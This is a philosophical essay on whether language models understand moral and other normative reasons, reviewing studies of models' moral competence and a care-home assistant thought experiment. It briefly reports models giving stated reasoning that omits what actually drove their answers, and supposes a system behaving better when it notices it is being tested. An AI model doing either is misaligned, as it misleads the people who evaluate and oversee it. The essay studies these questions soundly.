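A language model can usually produce a fluent moral explanation on request, so its explanation is weaker evidence than one from GRACE would be. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. An assistant that tells the paramedic about the insulin because he is wearing a uniform performs as well as one that tells him because the resident might die. Their performance would differ if someone who wasn't a paramedic came in a borrowed uniform, because the first assistant would tell him too.

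Haas and colleagues want evidence of competence partly because it would help predict a model's future behaviour. UAB, one author's university, gives the example of deciding how to allocate organ transplants, where no one could check every case in advance. Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. They also warn that moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context, and that a model used worldwide will have users with different moral views.

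An agent can be competent in this sense without understanding. The person Semler describes, who acts on the right considerations by consulting a moral rulebook, would be competent by Haas and colleagues' definition. A test of competence therefore measures whether an agent responds to the right considerations, which is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert opinion. Only 33 required any justification, and just three examined whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. By the survey's count, only one study gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered in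 it. The others used stories with nearly all the irrelevant detail already removed.

An examiner who writes a tidy story has already picked out the considerations that the assistant is supposed to notice. One example is "A resident who has not consented to disclosure is unconscious, and a paramedic needs her diagnosis."

### Hiding what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models without this help. They gave twelve short moral stories from earlier research to GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since superseded all six. Each model had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, say why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and name any further information needed. Twenty-two members of the public did the same task for three stories each. Then 590 other people compared pairs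 of answers, without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of the five points.

The models did at least as well as the public on every measure, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, scoring 0.33 on a log-odds scale where the public's answers are at zero. This means that a judge would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the public's about 58% of the time.

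For a second experiment, the researchers took new stories from an unpublished collection, removed words like "steal" that reveal what is at stake, and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than the public at finding those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, at −0.35, which means a judge would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighting the features, but no model was significantly worse at explaining why they mattered or at drawing a conclusion. Professional philosophers, included for comparison, did no better than the public on any measure.

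If this is right, these models were worse at noticing reasons than at explaining them. That is almost the reverse of the experienced nurse who knows at once that she shouldn't repeat a confidence but can't say why. The models look better than the nurse on Hills's account, since they can explain, but worse on Sliwa's.

However, the drop from the first experiment to the second has several possible causes. The models may have seen the first set of stories in training, and the judges were mostly North American in the first experiment but mostly British in the second. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first answer, so both experiments understate how well the models did relative to people. The judges were members of the public, so the scores measure what ordinary readers find convincing.

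Several of the same researchers later reached a more favourable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, on a thousand generated cases. Those four are much more recent than the models in the earlier study, though they also have successors by now. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding something irrelevant, such as a short emotional story, some extra details or an old conversation about something else. They used this comparison instead of asking people to mark the answers. A model that can identify what matters morally should give much the same list both times.

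To compare the lists, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers and scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Lists for the same case with and without the distraction had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently affected the content much less. A far smaller model from 2024 did much worse, so the measure can detect failure.

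The researchers admit that a model could pass by giving the same vague answer to everything. Their figures make the extreme version of this unlikely, because such a model would also give similar lists for unrelated cases, and these models didn't. A more serious problem is that the score averages all the features. If a model lists ten features and the distraction makes it leave out only that the resident is unconscious, the average will barely change, even though the model has omitted the one fact that should change its decision.

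The new cases are also easier in one respect. In 2025 the researchers removed morally loaded words from the stories. In 2026 they selected cases using a dictionary of moral vocabulary, rejecting any in which such words were too rare and favouring the clearest examples of each kind of moral concern. A model might therefore find the relevant features by detecting words like "betrayed", even when they are surrounded by irrelevant detail. So the 2026 study shows that newer models are hard to distract, but not that they would pass the harder 2025 test.

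Even a model that always finds the right features may not base its judgement on them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) mention earlier work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that work. The two results are compatible, at least in principle. After reading about somebody's lovely holiday, an assistant could list consent and danger as before and still become more willing to answer the neighbour. It would then recognise the relevant considerations but let something else affect its decision, which is a failure of competence.

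### Stated reasons and actual reasons

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch of this kind between models' statements and their choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that would save his wife, and collected more than 600 answers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which newer models have superseded. Other language models sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for social rules, to abstract principles.

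About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages. The researchers put the figure for people at about 20%, with roughly half at the fourth stage, where people mostly appeal to law and social order. Each model also stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training with human approval has taught models to talk like people with mature moral views, without the development that normally leads people to talk that way.

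These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Kohlberg's stages describe how people develop, and there is no obvious reason why a model trained on philosophers' books should resemble the average adult. Staying at one stage is not suspicious either. A Kantian would appeal to abstract principles in all six dilemmas, but to different principles about lying and about stealing. Kasat and colleagues say that the models gave indistinguishable answers to different problems, but their measure shows only that the answers were at the same level. They also concede that the top stages resemble what developers train models to say, so the scoring may partly reward a style.

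Overall, the models' reasons matched their choices fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models tended to give high-minded justifications for choices that the researchers classed at a lower stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason at length.

This is good evidence that the stated reasons didn't determine the choices only if choices themselves have stages, which is doubtful. One man may refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison, and another because he thinks he has no right to someone else's property, whatever the benefit to him. They make the same choice for reasons at opposite ends of Kohlberg's scale, so a model that refuses on principle isn't being inconsistent. Kasat and colleagues propose a better test for future work. They would give models pairs of dilemmas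 in which the impressive-sounding answer differs from the right action, and see which one a model chooses.

There is independent evidence that models' explanations can mislead. Kasat and colleagues cite studies, including one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in which models wrote out reasoning that omitted what had affected their answers. The care-home assistant might say that it told the paramedic because the resident could die, when it actually did so because his message contained the word "emergency". People do this too, but it matters for any test that relies on explanations. Hills's abilities include drawing a conclusion *from* a reason, and a model that reaches its verdict first and finds a good reason afterwards has not done that.

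An examiner can find out whether the assistant responded to the word or the danger by using cases that have only one of them, or by looking inside the model. Kasat and colleagues mention work by Schacht and Lanquillon, who disabled parts of a network to see what changed (a method called ablation) and identified groups of artificial neurons that specialise in particular kinds of moral concern.

Studies like this could show that something inside a model tracks harm or loyalty, and that the model doesn't merely look up its answers. Because they concern what produces the model's behaviour, they are evidence about whether it follows a norm in the looser sense. They are weaker evidence about understanding. Disabling the neurons that respond to harm would change the model's moral judgements even if those neurons only tracked what people *call* harmful, which is roughly what some philosophers think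 psychopaths know.

### Disputes about the marking

Zhu and Lazar think that researchers have been marking the models unfairly. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should make. Even the strongest models had earned about 60 to 75% of the marks, which seemed poor.

But the philosophers' marking schemes were lists of points, while the models had written essays, and a good essay leaves some points out. So Zhu and Lazar also asked the models to write marking schemes, and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes these captured in a sample of 100 cases.

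| Model | Marks for its essays (%) | Share of the philosophers' points in its own marking schemes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

This makes it hard to claim that the models don't know which considerations matter. But the four small models at the bottom of the table, which are old and weak, did almost as well as the leading ones, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. A task on which weak and strong models score so similarly probably measures knowledge of what tends to come up in moral dilemmas. An assistant could list consent, danger, the family's feelings and the law for every request at the front desk, and still not see that the danger is the deciding consideration when the paramedic asks.

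Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only one side had made. In 100 cases, the models had 5,748, counted across eleven models, and the philosophers had 2,542. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the problem, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The philosophers had slightly more extra points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not be moral considerations.

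Finally, they found that rewriting parts of the marking schemes raised the average mark over 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%. Under the benchmark's own instructions, each point should be one that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the philosophers' points broke this requirement, often because they demanded something too specific. It rewrote those points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes.

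Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original marks underestimated the models. They are probably right that some points in the marking scheme were too specific. But making a point more general almost always makes it easier to earn, so we should expect marks to rise whatever the quality of the essays. Two of the models being marked also helped to rewrite the scheme. After the change, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the revised test can't separate good moral analysis from merely adequate analysis. Nobody asked people to write the essays, so we also don't know whether the original 70% was a bad mark.

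The study weakens the case for pessimism, because a low mark on MoReBench no longer shows that a model has missed the relevant considerations, but it doesn't establish that models understand those considerations. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Knowing about a case and acting in one

All the experiments described so far gave language models written cases that they were plainly meant to discuss. Kilov and colleagues say that such experiments measure "analytical moral competence", from which one can't infer how a model will behave in practice. Snoswell and colleagues likewise distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them. They think that current models are much better at understanding moral reasons, and that developers could use this understanding to train better behaviour. For example, a model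 that can tell a good answer from a bad one could grade another model's attempts.

Few researchers have tested behaviour directly. Only two of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested models in situations that changed in response to their actions. A proper test of the care-home assistant might last a month. The assistant would deal with deliveries, lost spectacles and visitors' questions about lunch. One afternoon, a man would ring, say he was a resident's cousin and ask which tablets she takes. The assistant would have to recognise, without being told, that this was a question about ethics, find out who he was and remember what the resident had said about her family a fortnight earlier.

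GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other models in the 2026 studies were strong when researchers tested them, and newer ones might do better at this. But a higher score on written cases wouldn't show that they do, because the models might only have become better at writing about ethics.

Suppose the assistant writes an excellent essay on confidentiality and then tells the cousin about the tablets when he rings for the tenth time. It has failed to conform to the house rule, but internalists and externalists about moral motivation may still disagree about whether it understood why it should keep quiet. The recording of the call won't settle that disagreement, though it might show whether the assistant hesitated, asked the cousin for proof of who he was or offered to have the resident ring him back.

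## Whether the weak sense is enough for understanding

An assistant that gives in to the cousin on his tenth call may still be able to explain the confidentiality rule as well as anyone in the building. There is a short argument that this ability is enough for understanding some normative reasons.

1. If a fact helps to explain why an act is correct under a rule, that fact is a reason for the act, and it is normative in the weak sense.
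2. An agent understands such a reason if it can follow and give explanations that cite it and can draw the right conclusions from it in new cases.
3. Some artificial agents can do this for some rules.
4. So some artificial agents understand some normative reasons in the weak sense.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

Semler would reject step 3, at least for the systems that existed in January 2025. In a thesis, Semler argues that those systems had no mental states, whether having them means being interpretable as having them or having the right kind of internal representations. If Semler is right and understanding requires a mind, those systems couldn't understand even the rules of chess. Semler also argues that they had only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires. Models have improved a good deal since then,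 which is more relevant to the claim about competence than to the claim about minds. Step 3 requires only that some machine can explain and extend some rule, such as the rule about pinned bishops, and the rule need not be moral.

Step 2 has more opponents. Véliz would also require feeling for understanding, strong internalists would require motivation, and Fenoglio would require a position in a practice. But Véliz and the internalists are talking about morality, and nobody thinks a player has to feel anything to understand castling. Fenoglio's condition, however, applies to every norm, so someone who accepts it should reject the argument even for chess.

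Daniel Wodak would reject step 1. As McPherson and Plunkett explain, he thinks a merely weak reason is to a real one as a fake duck is to a duck. On this view, a merely weak reason isn't a reason at all, and a real reason isn't a weak one with something added. David Enoch has likewise compared legal reasons to imaginary friends. This is why he compares talk of such reasons to talk about a novel.

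McPherson and Plunkett doubt Wodak's view. Suppose a chess player could force checkmate by sacrificing her bishop, but the tournament hall has just caught fire. She really ought to leave. Someone watching online says she ought to sacrifice the bishop, and this seems true even though he isn't pretending that chess matters more than the fire. Even if Wodak is right, we could still say that the assistant understands what counts as a reason according to the house rule, much as a reader can understand why Sherlock Holmes suspects the butler. Rejecting step 1 changes the name for what the assistant understands but doesn't change its abilities.

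Other philosophers can accept all three premises and object to the words "in the weak sense". Evan Tiffany thinks there are many standards we could use to weigh considerations, and none has a special status. Derek Baker thinks an "authoritative ought" is just one more ought. He argues that when people try to say what is special about it, they offer either metaphors or another ought, for instance that this is the ought we *ought* to use. If Tiffany or Baker is right, there is no stronger kind of normative reason for the assistant to have missed.

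### Three assistants

Suppose the care home tries out three assistants. Tracker follows the house rule and can explain what it requires. Interpreter also knows the rule's purpose and uses it to interpret the rule. Objector can do all this too, and also believes that telling people about a resident's illness without her consent would normally be wrong whatever the rule was.

| What happens | Tracker | Interpreter | Objector |
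|---|---|---|---|
| The manager repeals the rule, and the neighbour asks about the diabetes | Tells him, since nothing forbids it | Tells him, but warns the manager that residents may stop confiding in the staff | Refuses, since the resident hasn't agreed |
| The manager extends the rule to forbid telling residents their own diagnoses, and a resident asks about hers | Refuses | Tells her, since the rule is meant to give her control over the information | Tells her, since it would be wrong to keep it from her |
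| The paramedic asks about the unconscious resident | Refuses | Tells him, since she would want him to know | Tells him, since she could die |
| The assistant moves to a home that posts every diagnosis in the lobby so that visitors can help in an emergency | Posts them | Posts them, and can explain what each home's rule is for | Refuses unless the residents have agreed |

The paramedic's request distinguishes Tracker from Interpreter and Objector, who give him the same answer. Interpreter and Objector also agree about the resident who asks for her own diagnosis. An examiner can tell them apart only by removing or reversing the rule, which shows that Interpreter cared about privacy only as the purpose of a rule.

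Objector's refusal to post the diagnoses doesn't mean that it ignores conventions. If the residents of the other home chose to live there knowing that diagnoses are posted in the lobby, they have agreed to this, and Objector can post theirs without wronging them.

The table describes how the assistants behave, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A developer could get Objector's answers by adding a second rule about consent, and if she then deleted that rule, Objector might behave just like Tracker. Conversely, an assistant that gave Interpreter's answers might understand what it is for an act to be wrong whatever the rules are, but think that gossip about diabetes isn't wrong.

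If the numbered argument is right, all three assistants understand some normative reasons. Tracker understands why telling the neighbour would break the rule, and Interpreter also understands why the home has the rule. Critics think the argument attributes to Tracker something that only Objector could have.

### Changing the sense of "reason"

A critic might object that the argument equivocates on "understand," because the assistant understands reasons in one sense and we then credit it with understanding them in another.

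The words do vary in this way. On Angelika Kratzer's influential account, the meaning of an "ought" sentence depends on a set of possible situations and a way of ranking them, both supplied by the context. Roughly, an agent ought to do whatever it does in the highest-ranked situations. The assistant ought to say nothing to the paramedic if we rank situations by how well they comply with the house rule, but it ought to tell the paramedic if we rank them by the resident's chances of survival. Both statements can be true. "Reason" is just as flexible, since people also speak of chess reasons and fashion reasons.

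It would therefore be a mistake to continue the argument like this:

5. Normative reasons bear on what one really ought to do.
6. So some artificial agents understand what bears on what one really ought to do.

Step 5 is true of authoritative reasons, but step 4 is about weak ones. A company would mislead its customers if it advertised its assistant as understanding "normative reasons" and left them to infer step 5.

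The original argument stops at step 4 and uses "normative" in the same sense throughout, so it doesn't make this mistake. The critic can reply that the conclusion is then too modest to matter. The conclusion is modest, but moral requirements have weak normativity too, so an assistant that can explain why lying to a resident falls short of ordinary moral standards understands something about lying that the nurse also understands. She may understand more than that, but the ambiguity complaint leaves open what more there would be.

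### The Catholic expert in Rabbinical law

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his own religion very well and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. Both know that the friend's answer describes what the man should do from the Orthodox point of view, not what the friend thinks he really ought to do. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, also quotes a simpler case, in which Raz, who isn't a vegetarian, tells a vegetarian friend at dinner, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz doesn't think that the meat is a reason against eating it.

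Raz called such statements detached. As Carpentier, in *Legal Statements*, explains, the speaker adopts the point of view of someone who accepts the norm but doesn't share it. This differs from describing what people do or think. An agency nurse on her first day at the care home could say any of these things:

- "Staff here get into trouble if they discuss a diagnosis." This is about how people behave.
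- "Staff here think they mustn't discuss a diagnosis." This is about what people accept.
- "You mustn't discuss his diagnosis", when she thinks the rule is silly. This is a detached statement.
- "You mustn't discuss his diagnosis", when she accepts the rule. Raz calls this a committed statement.

One objection to the numbered argument is that the assistant may be speaking with detachment, as the Catholic expert does, when it says "I mustn't tell you". It would then know what counts as a reason from the home's point of view, but it wouldn't recognise any reasons itself, because nothing counts as a reason from its own point of view.

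The obvious reply is that the Catholic expert understands the reasons of Rabbinical law better than the believer does. He can explain the rulings and extend them to cases the believer has never thought of. It would be odd to deny that he understands them just because he is Catholic. If he does understand them, an agent can understand a norm's reasons without accepting the norm.

*What* he understands depends on what he means by "should". Raz thought "ought" means the same in law as in morality, and that a detached speaker uses it in its ordinary sense without committing himself. H. L. A. Hart thought it means different things in the two. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* argues that Raz's examples involve only an "ought" that is relative to some norm, or one that isn't normative at all.

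McBride reads the expert's advice as a hidden conditional. One might first try this:

- If you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, then you ought to do *A*.

The trouble is that anyone with the intention could then infer that he ought to do *A*, as though intending to follow a code were enough to make its demands binding. So McBride puts the whole conditional under the "ought":

- You ought to make this true: if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you do *A*.

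You can comply either by doing *A* or by giving up the intention. The same analysis implies that you ought to make it true that if you intend to be a serial killer, you murder several people. McBride points out that the norm against murder is far more important, so you should comply by giving up the intention. McBride takes the "ought" in these conditionals to come from a requirement to be coherent, and leaves open whether detached statements give anyone a reason.

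If the expert's "should" is only relative to a norm, he needs only the weak sense of "reason" to give his advice, and Tracker could give the same sort of advice about the house rule. On McBride's reading, he also has to see that a person's intentions and actions should fit together. If Raz is right, the expert uses the same "ought" that a committed believer does, so he must have the concept of what one really ought to do, even though he doesn't himself apply it to Rabbinical law. An assistant that gave the same advice in the same sense would also need that concept.

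The critic has a better reply, which is that the Catholic expert accepts some norms himself. He has his own religion and presumably thinks he really ought to keep his promises, so he knows what it is to accept a norm and can imagine accepting a different one. An assistant might be detached from every norm it talks about, and so have no experience of accepting a norm to draw on.

Whether this matters depends on what a standpoint of one's own contributes. It might give the expert knowledge of what people do when they accept a norm. They follow it when it is inconvenient, criticise others who break it and apologise when they break it themselves. An assistant could learn all this from other people. If a standpoint contributes something that can't be learned from other people, such as the feeling of being bound, we return to the dispute about consciousness. In either case, the objection doesn't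 show that the assistant misunderstands the house rule, though it does make it doubtful that the assistant takes anything to be a reason *for itself*.

### Mistaking morality for a convention

Suppose someone hears the word "God" for the first time at a village church and concludes that it refers to the chairman of the parish council. Much of what he believes about God matches what the congregation believes, such as that God has views on how people should behave and that people ask him for things on Sundays. But he has misunderstood what the congregation is talking about, and atheists and believers would agree that he has.

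On one view, an assistant that treats morality as a set of conventions makes a similar mistake. If people who call cruelty wrong mean that it is wrong regardless of anyone's rules, then an assistant that takes them to mean "cruelty isn't done here" has misunderstood them. An error theorist like Olson should agree, though he thinks such claims are never true.

This objection doesn't affect what the assistant understands about chess or the visitors' book, because those norms are conventions. Someone who thinks it would be deeply wrong to sign the visitors' book in pencil, even if the manager said it was fine, makes the opposite mistake and misunderstands the book. The numbered argument was only about *some* rules, so the objection doesn't refute it.

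The objection blocks an inference from an assistant's grasp of rules in general to a grasp of morality. How strongly it does so depends on whether moral claims purport to be authoritative. Finlay holds that they are relative to a standard that speakers leave unstated, and on that view the assistant's mistake would be much smaller. The assistant would still be wrong to treat the standard as local if most people who condemn cruelty have in mind a standard that they apply everywhere.

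An assistant can also know that people take morality to be authoritative without sharing that view. It might say, "Most people think this would be wrong even if every rule allowed it, and that is part of what they mean by calling it wrong." A philosopher who rejects morality could say the same without confusing morality with etiquette. The objection therefore counts against an assistant that explains cruelty and pencil marks in the same way, but not against every assistant that doesn't itself take morality to be authoritative.

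### If there are no irreducible reasons

The objections so far compare the assistant with a nurse who understands something it doesn't. If error theory is true, it is hard to say what that could be.

1. Nobody understands how a fact counts in favour of an act unless it does count in favour of it.
2. If error theory is true, no fact counts in favour of any act irreducibly.
3. So if error theory is true, the nurse doesn't understand any irreducible reasons.
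4. So if error theory is true, the difference between her and the assistant can't be that she understands irreducible reasons and it doesn't.

The parity argument about reasons for belief is meant to refute error theory. The argument here draws a parity between people and machines, and is neutral on whether error theory is true. A realist can accept every step and still say that irreducible reasons exist and that the nurse understands them. But if an error theorist says that machines don't understand moral reasons, and means irreducible ones, the claim applies equally to people.

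He has two other ways to compare them. One is to ask which better understands the reducible reasons, such as those that come from the house rule, the nurse's job and the resident's wishes. A machine might do well here, and it would probably beat most nurses on some subjects, such as the wording of a long confidentiality policy.

The other is to ask who has the *concept* of an irreducible reason. People can have a concept of something that doesn't exist. McPherson and Plunkett mention the luminiferous ether, the substance that many physicists once thought light waves travelled through. Those physicists could think about the ether even though it doesn't exist, but a schoolboy who had only memorised the word could not. Likewise, the nurse could have the concept of something that counts against an act whatever the rules are, even if nothing does, and an assistant could lack that concept.

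Not everyone would accept this description of the nurse. According to some non-cognitivists, her thought that she ought to tell the paramedic is more like cheering for a team and isn't about any fact, real or imagined, so having the concept would be a matter of having the right attitudes. Baker doubts that talk of authority makes sense at all. McPherson and Plunkett distinguish this doubt from the view that nothing is authoritative. "The largest prime number" makes sense even though there isn't one, whereas Lewis Carroll's "slithy toves" doesn't pick out even an imaginary kind of thing. If "authoritative reason" is like "slithy toves", the nurse has no advantage over the assistant, because there is no such concept for either of them to have.

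### What makes a concept authoritative

Even if the concept makes sense, something has to determine what an assistant is thinking about when it says that it "really ought" to tell the paramedic. It might be thinking about authoritative reasons, about what its developer's guidelines rank highest, or about what the people who rated its training answers tended to approve of.

Causes help to settle what many words are about. The word "tiger" is about tigers partly because tigers have had some effect on the people who use it. But some realists are non-naturalists, who hold that normative properties are irreducible to natural properties and "causally inefficacious", as Werner puts it in *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought*. On this view, wrongness has never had an effect on anyone, so it is unclear how a thought could come to be about wrongness at all.

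Non-naturalists have a related problem about knowledge, since they have to explain why it is no accident that our justified moral beliefs match the moral truths. Some start their explanation from people's competence with moral concepts. Werner (2020) rejects this strategy in *Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist*.

If non-naturalism is true, neither a nurse nor a language model has had causal contact with wrongness. This is a problem for anyone who says that the model can't think about wrongness because it has encountered only the word. The nurse has met suffering people, which the model hasn't, but suffering is a natural property, and knowing about it is supposed to fall short of knowing that it counts against an act.

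Having a word that refers to rightness wouldn't be enough for understanding in any case. Matti Eklund imagines a community with a word, "thgir", that refers to the same thing as our word "right". They never use it in deciding what to do or in assessing what anyone has done. They might note that returning a lost wallet is thgir just as they might note that the wallet is brown. McPherson and Plunkett think "thgir" doesn't even appear to be weakly normative. A model trained only to label acts "right" or "not right" could be in the same position, even if its labels were all accurate.

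Perhaps the concept's role in deliberation matters more. McPherson, writing alone, starts from a person torn between morality and prudence, who needs a concept especially suited to settling the conflict. He explains this suitability in terms of success, since the concept sets the standard for doing this sort of deliberation well. He and Plunkett raise two worries about this account. It isn't clear that settling such conflicts has any standard of success worth mentioning, and if it does, someone might reasonably not care whether she meets it.

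On Linda Radzik's more definite theory, a norm is authoritative for an agent if she endorses it on reflection and would still endorse it after examining it in light of her other norms. This explains why it stings to be told that you wouldn't hold a view if you thought it through. It also implies that a perfectly coherent Caligula ought to go on torturing people, and it leaves little room for the common thought that our values could all fit together and we could still be wrong about what to do.

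That thought is good evidence of a concept that isn't tied to any local standard. Interpreter can ask whether telling the neighbour complies with the house rule, the law and the wishes of the resident's family. If the answer is yes each time, Interpreter has no further question to ask, but Objector can still ask whether telling him would be wrong. Any current language model can write the sentence "This complies with all my guidelines and might still be wrong", so writing it is weak evidence of the concept. It would be stronger evidence if the doubt affected what the assistant did, so that it looked for considerations its guidelines had left out, delayed irreversible acts, and stopped looking once it had settled what it ought to do.

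Even this wouldn't rule out every alternative. Kripke's sceptic could suggest that by "wrong" the assistant means "wrong by the standards its developers would accept after long reflection", and all its behaviour might fit that reading. The sceptic could say something similar about the nurse and her profession. If nothing in the nurse's behaviour or causal history shows that she has the authoritative concept rather than the local one, people who are sure she has it can't fairly demand that the assistant prove it does too.

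### Prediction, advice and blame

Suppose the manager thinks he has bought Objector but has really bought Interpreter. He repeals the confidentiality rule to save paperwork, confident that nothing will change at the front desk, and by Friday the neighbour knows about the diabetes. If he had known only that the assistant understood the rule's reasons in the weak sense, he could have predicted its behaviour while the rule was in force, including in cases nobody considered when writing the rule, if the assistant grasped the rule's purpose. He would have had no grounds for predicting what it would do without the rule.

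A stronger prediction needs evidence about what an agent does when circumstances change. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) discusses John Rawls's idea that citizens can understand and apply principles of justice, and can act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls wanted to exclude people who comply only while it suits them. The paper therefore takes acting from a principle to be a disposition to comply across a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking the principle would benefit the agent. This disposition need not involve feeling, and researchers can test a machine for it, for example by putting the same system in the majority in a vote and then in the minority, and checking whether it applies the principles in the same way. Nobody can rerun a person's life like this. However, a clever system may notice that it is being tested and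 behave better than usual.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the leading language models already show "considerable normative competence". The models can explain the main moral and political theories at the level of a graduate exam, apply general commitments to particular cases, and govern their behaviour by long documents about values that go well beyond lists of what they may and may not do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also credit them with finding the morally relevant features of new cases. This is fair when those features are easy to see, but less clearly fair when they are hidden, as in the harder 2025 test by Kilov and colleagues.

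Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that this competence may not yet amount to the capacity Rawls described, and they don't think that today's systems are persons. Their test of acting from a principle is also a test of firmness. An assistant that kept winking every thirty seconds, as its rule required, despite bribery, threats and a fire would pass it. The test is more informative when combined with their requirement that the agent understand its principles, which for Rawls includes knowing the general beliefs that justify them. Tracker would fail that requirement, but Interpreter might meet both without any idea of authority.

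Advice is a separate matter. The Orthodox Jew can trust his Catholic friend about what Rabbinical law requires, but it would be strange to expect his friend's expertise in that law to settle whether he should remain Orthodox. Likewise, a resident's daughter can reasonably ask Tracker whether the house rule allows her to read her mother's file. If she asks whether she *should* read it, Tracker can only tell her again whether the rule allows it. Interpreter could tell her what her mother stands to lose, which is useful whether or not Interpreter thinks it matters.

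Semler would be more worried if the daughter let the assistant decide. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to existing AI systems is wrong even if their answers are accurate, because something that should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This is a reason for the daughter to decide for herself, but it doesn't seem to be a reason against asking for advice, since she is still the one who acts on it. But if she no longer thinks about the advice before acting on it, asking for advice differs little from letting the assistant decide.

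Blame requires more than prediction or advice does. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be morally responsible for what they do. When a person destroys a house, we can ask whether the act was wrong and also whether the person is to blame, but neither question arises when the wind destroys it. Semler thinks that existing AI systems can't act wrongly, and so can't deserve blame either. Whether or not that is right, understanding a rule in the weak sense isn't enough for moral wrongdoing or for blame. If Tracker tells the neighbour about the diabetes, it has broken the house rule, just as a chess program with a bug may make an illegal move. The first candidates for blame are the people who built Tracker and put it on the front desk.

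Detachment makes the gap easier to see. If the Catholic expert doesn't bother to check a ruling and his friend breaks the Sabbath as a result, the friend can fairly blame him for being careless with someone who relied on him, not for breaking Rabbinical law. The expert has never accepted that law, but he does accept that he shouldn't be careless with people who rely on him. An assistant might know the law just as well and make the same mistake, but the friend could blame it in the same way only if it accepted some norm on its own account.
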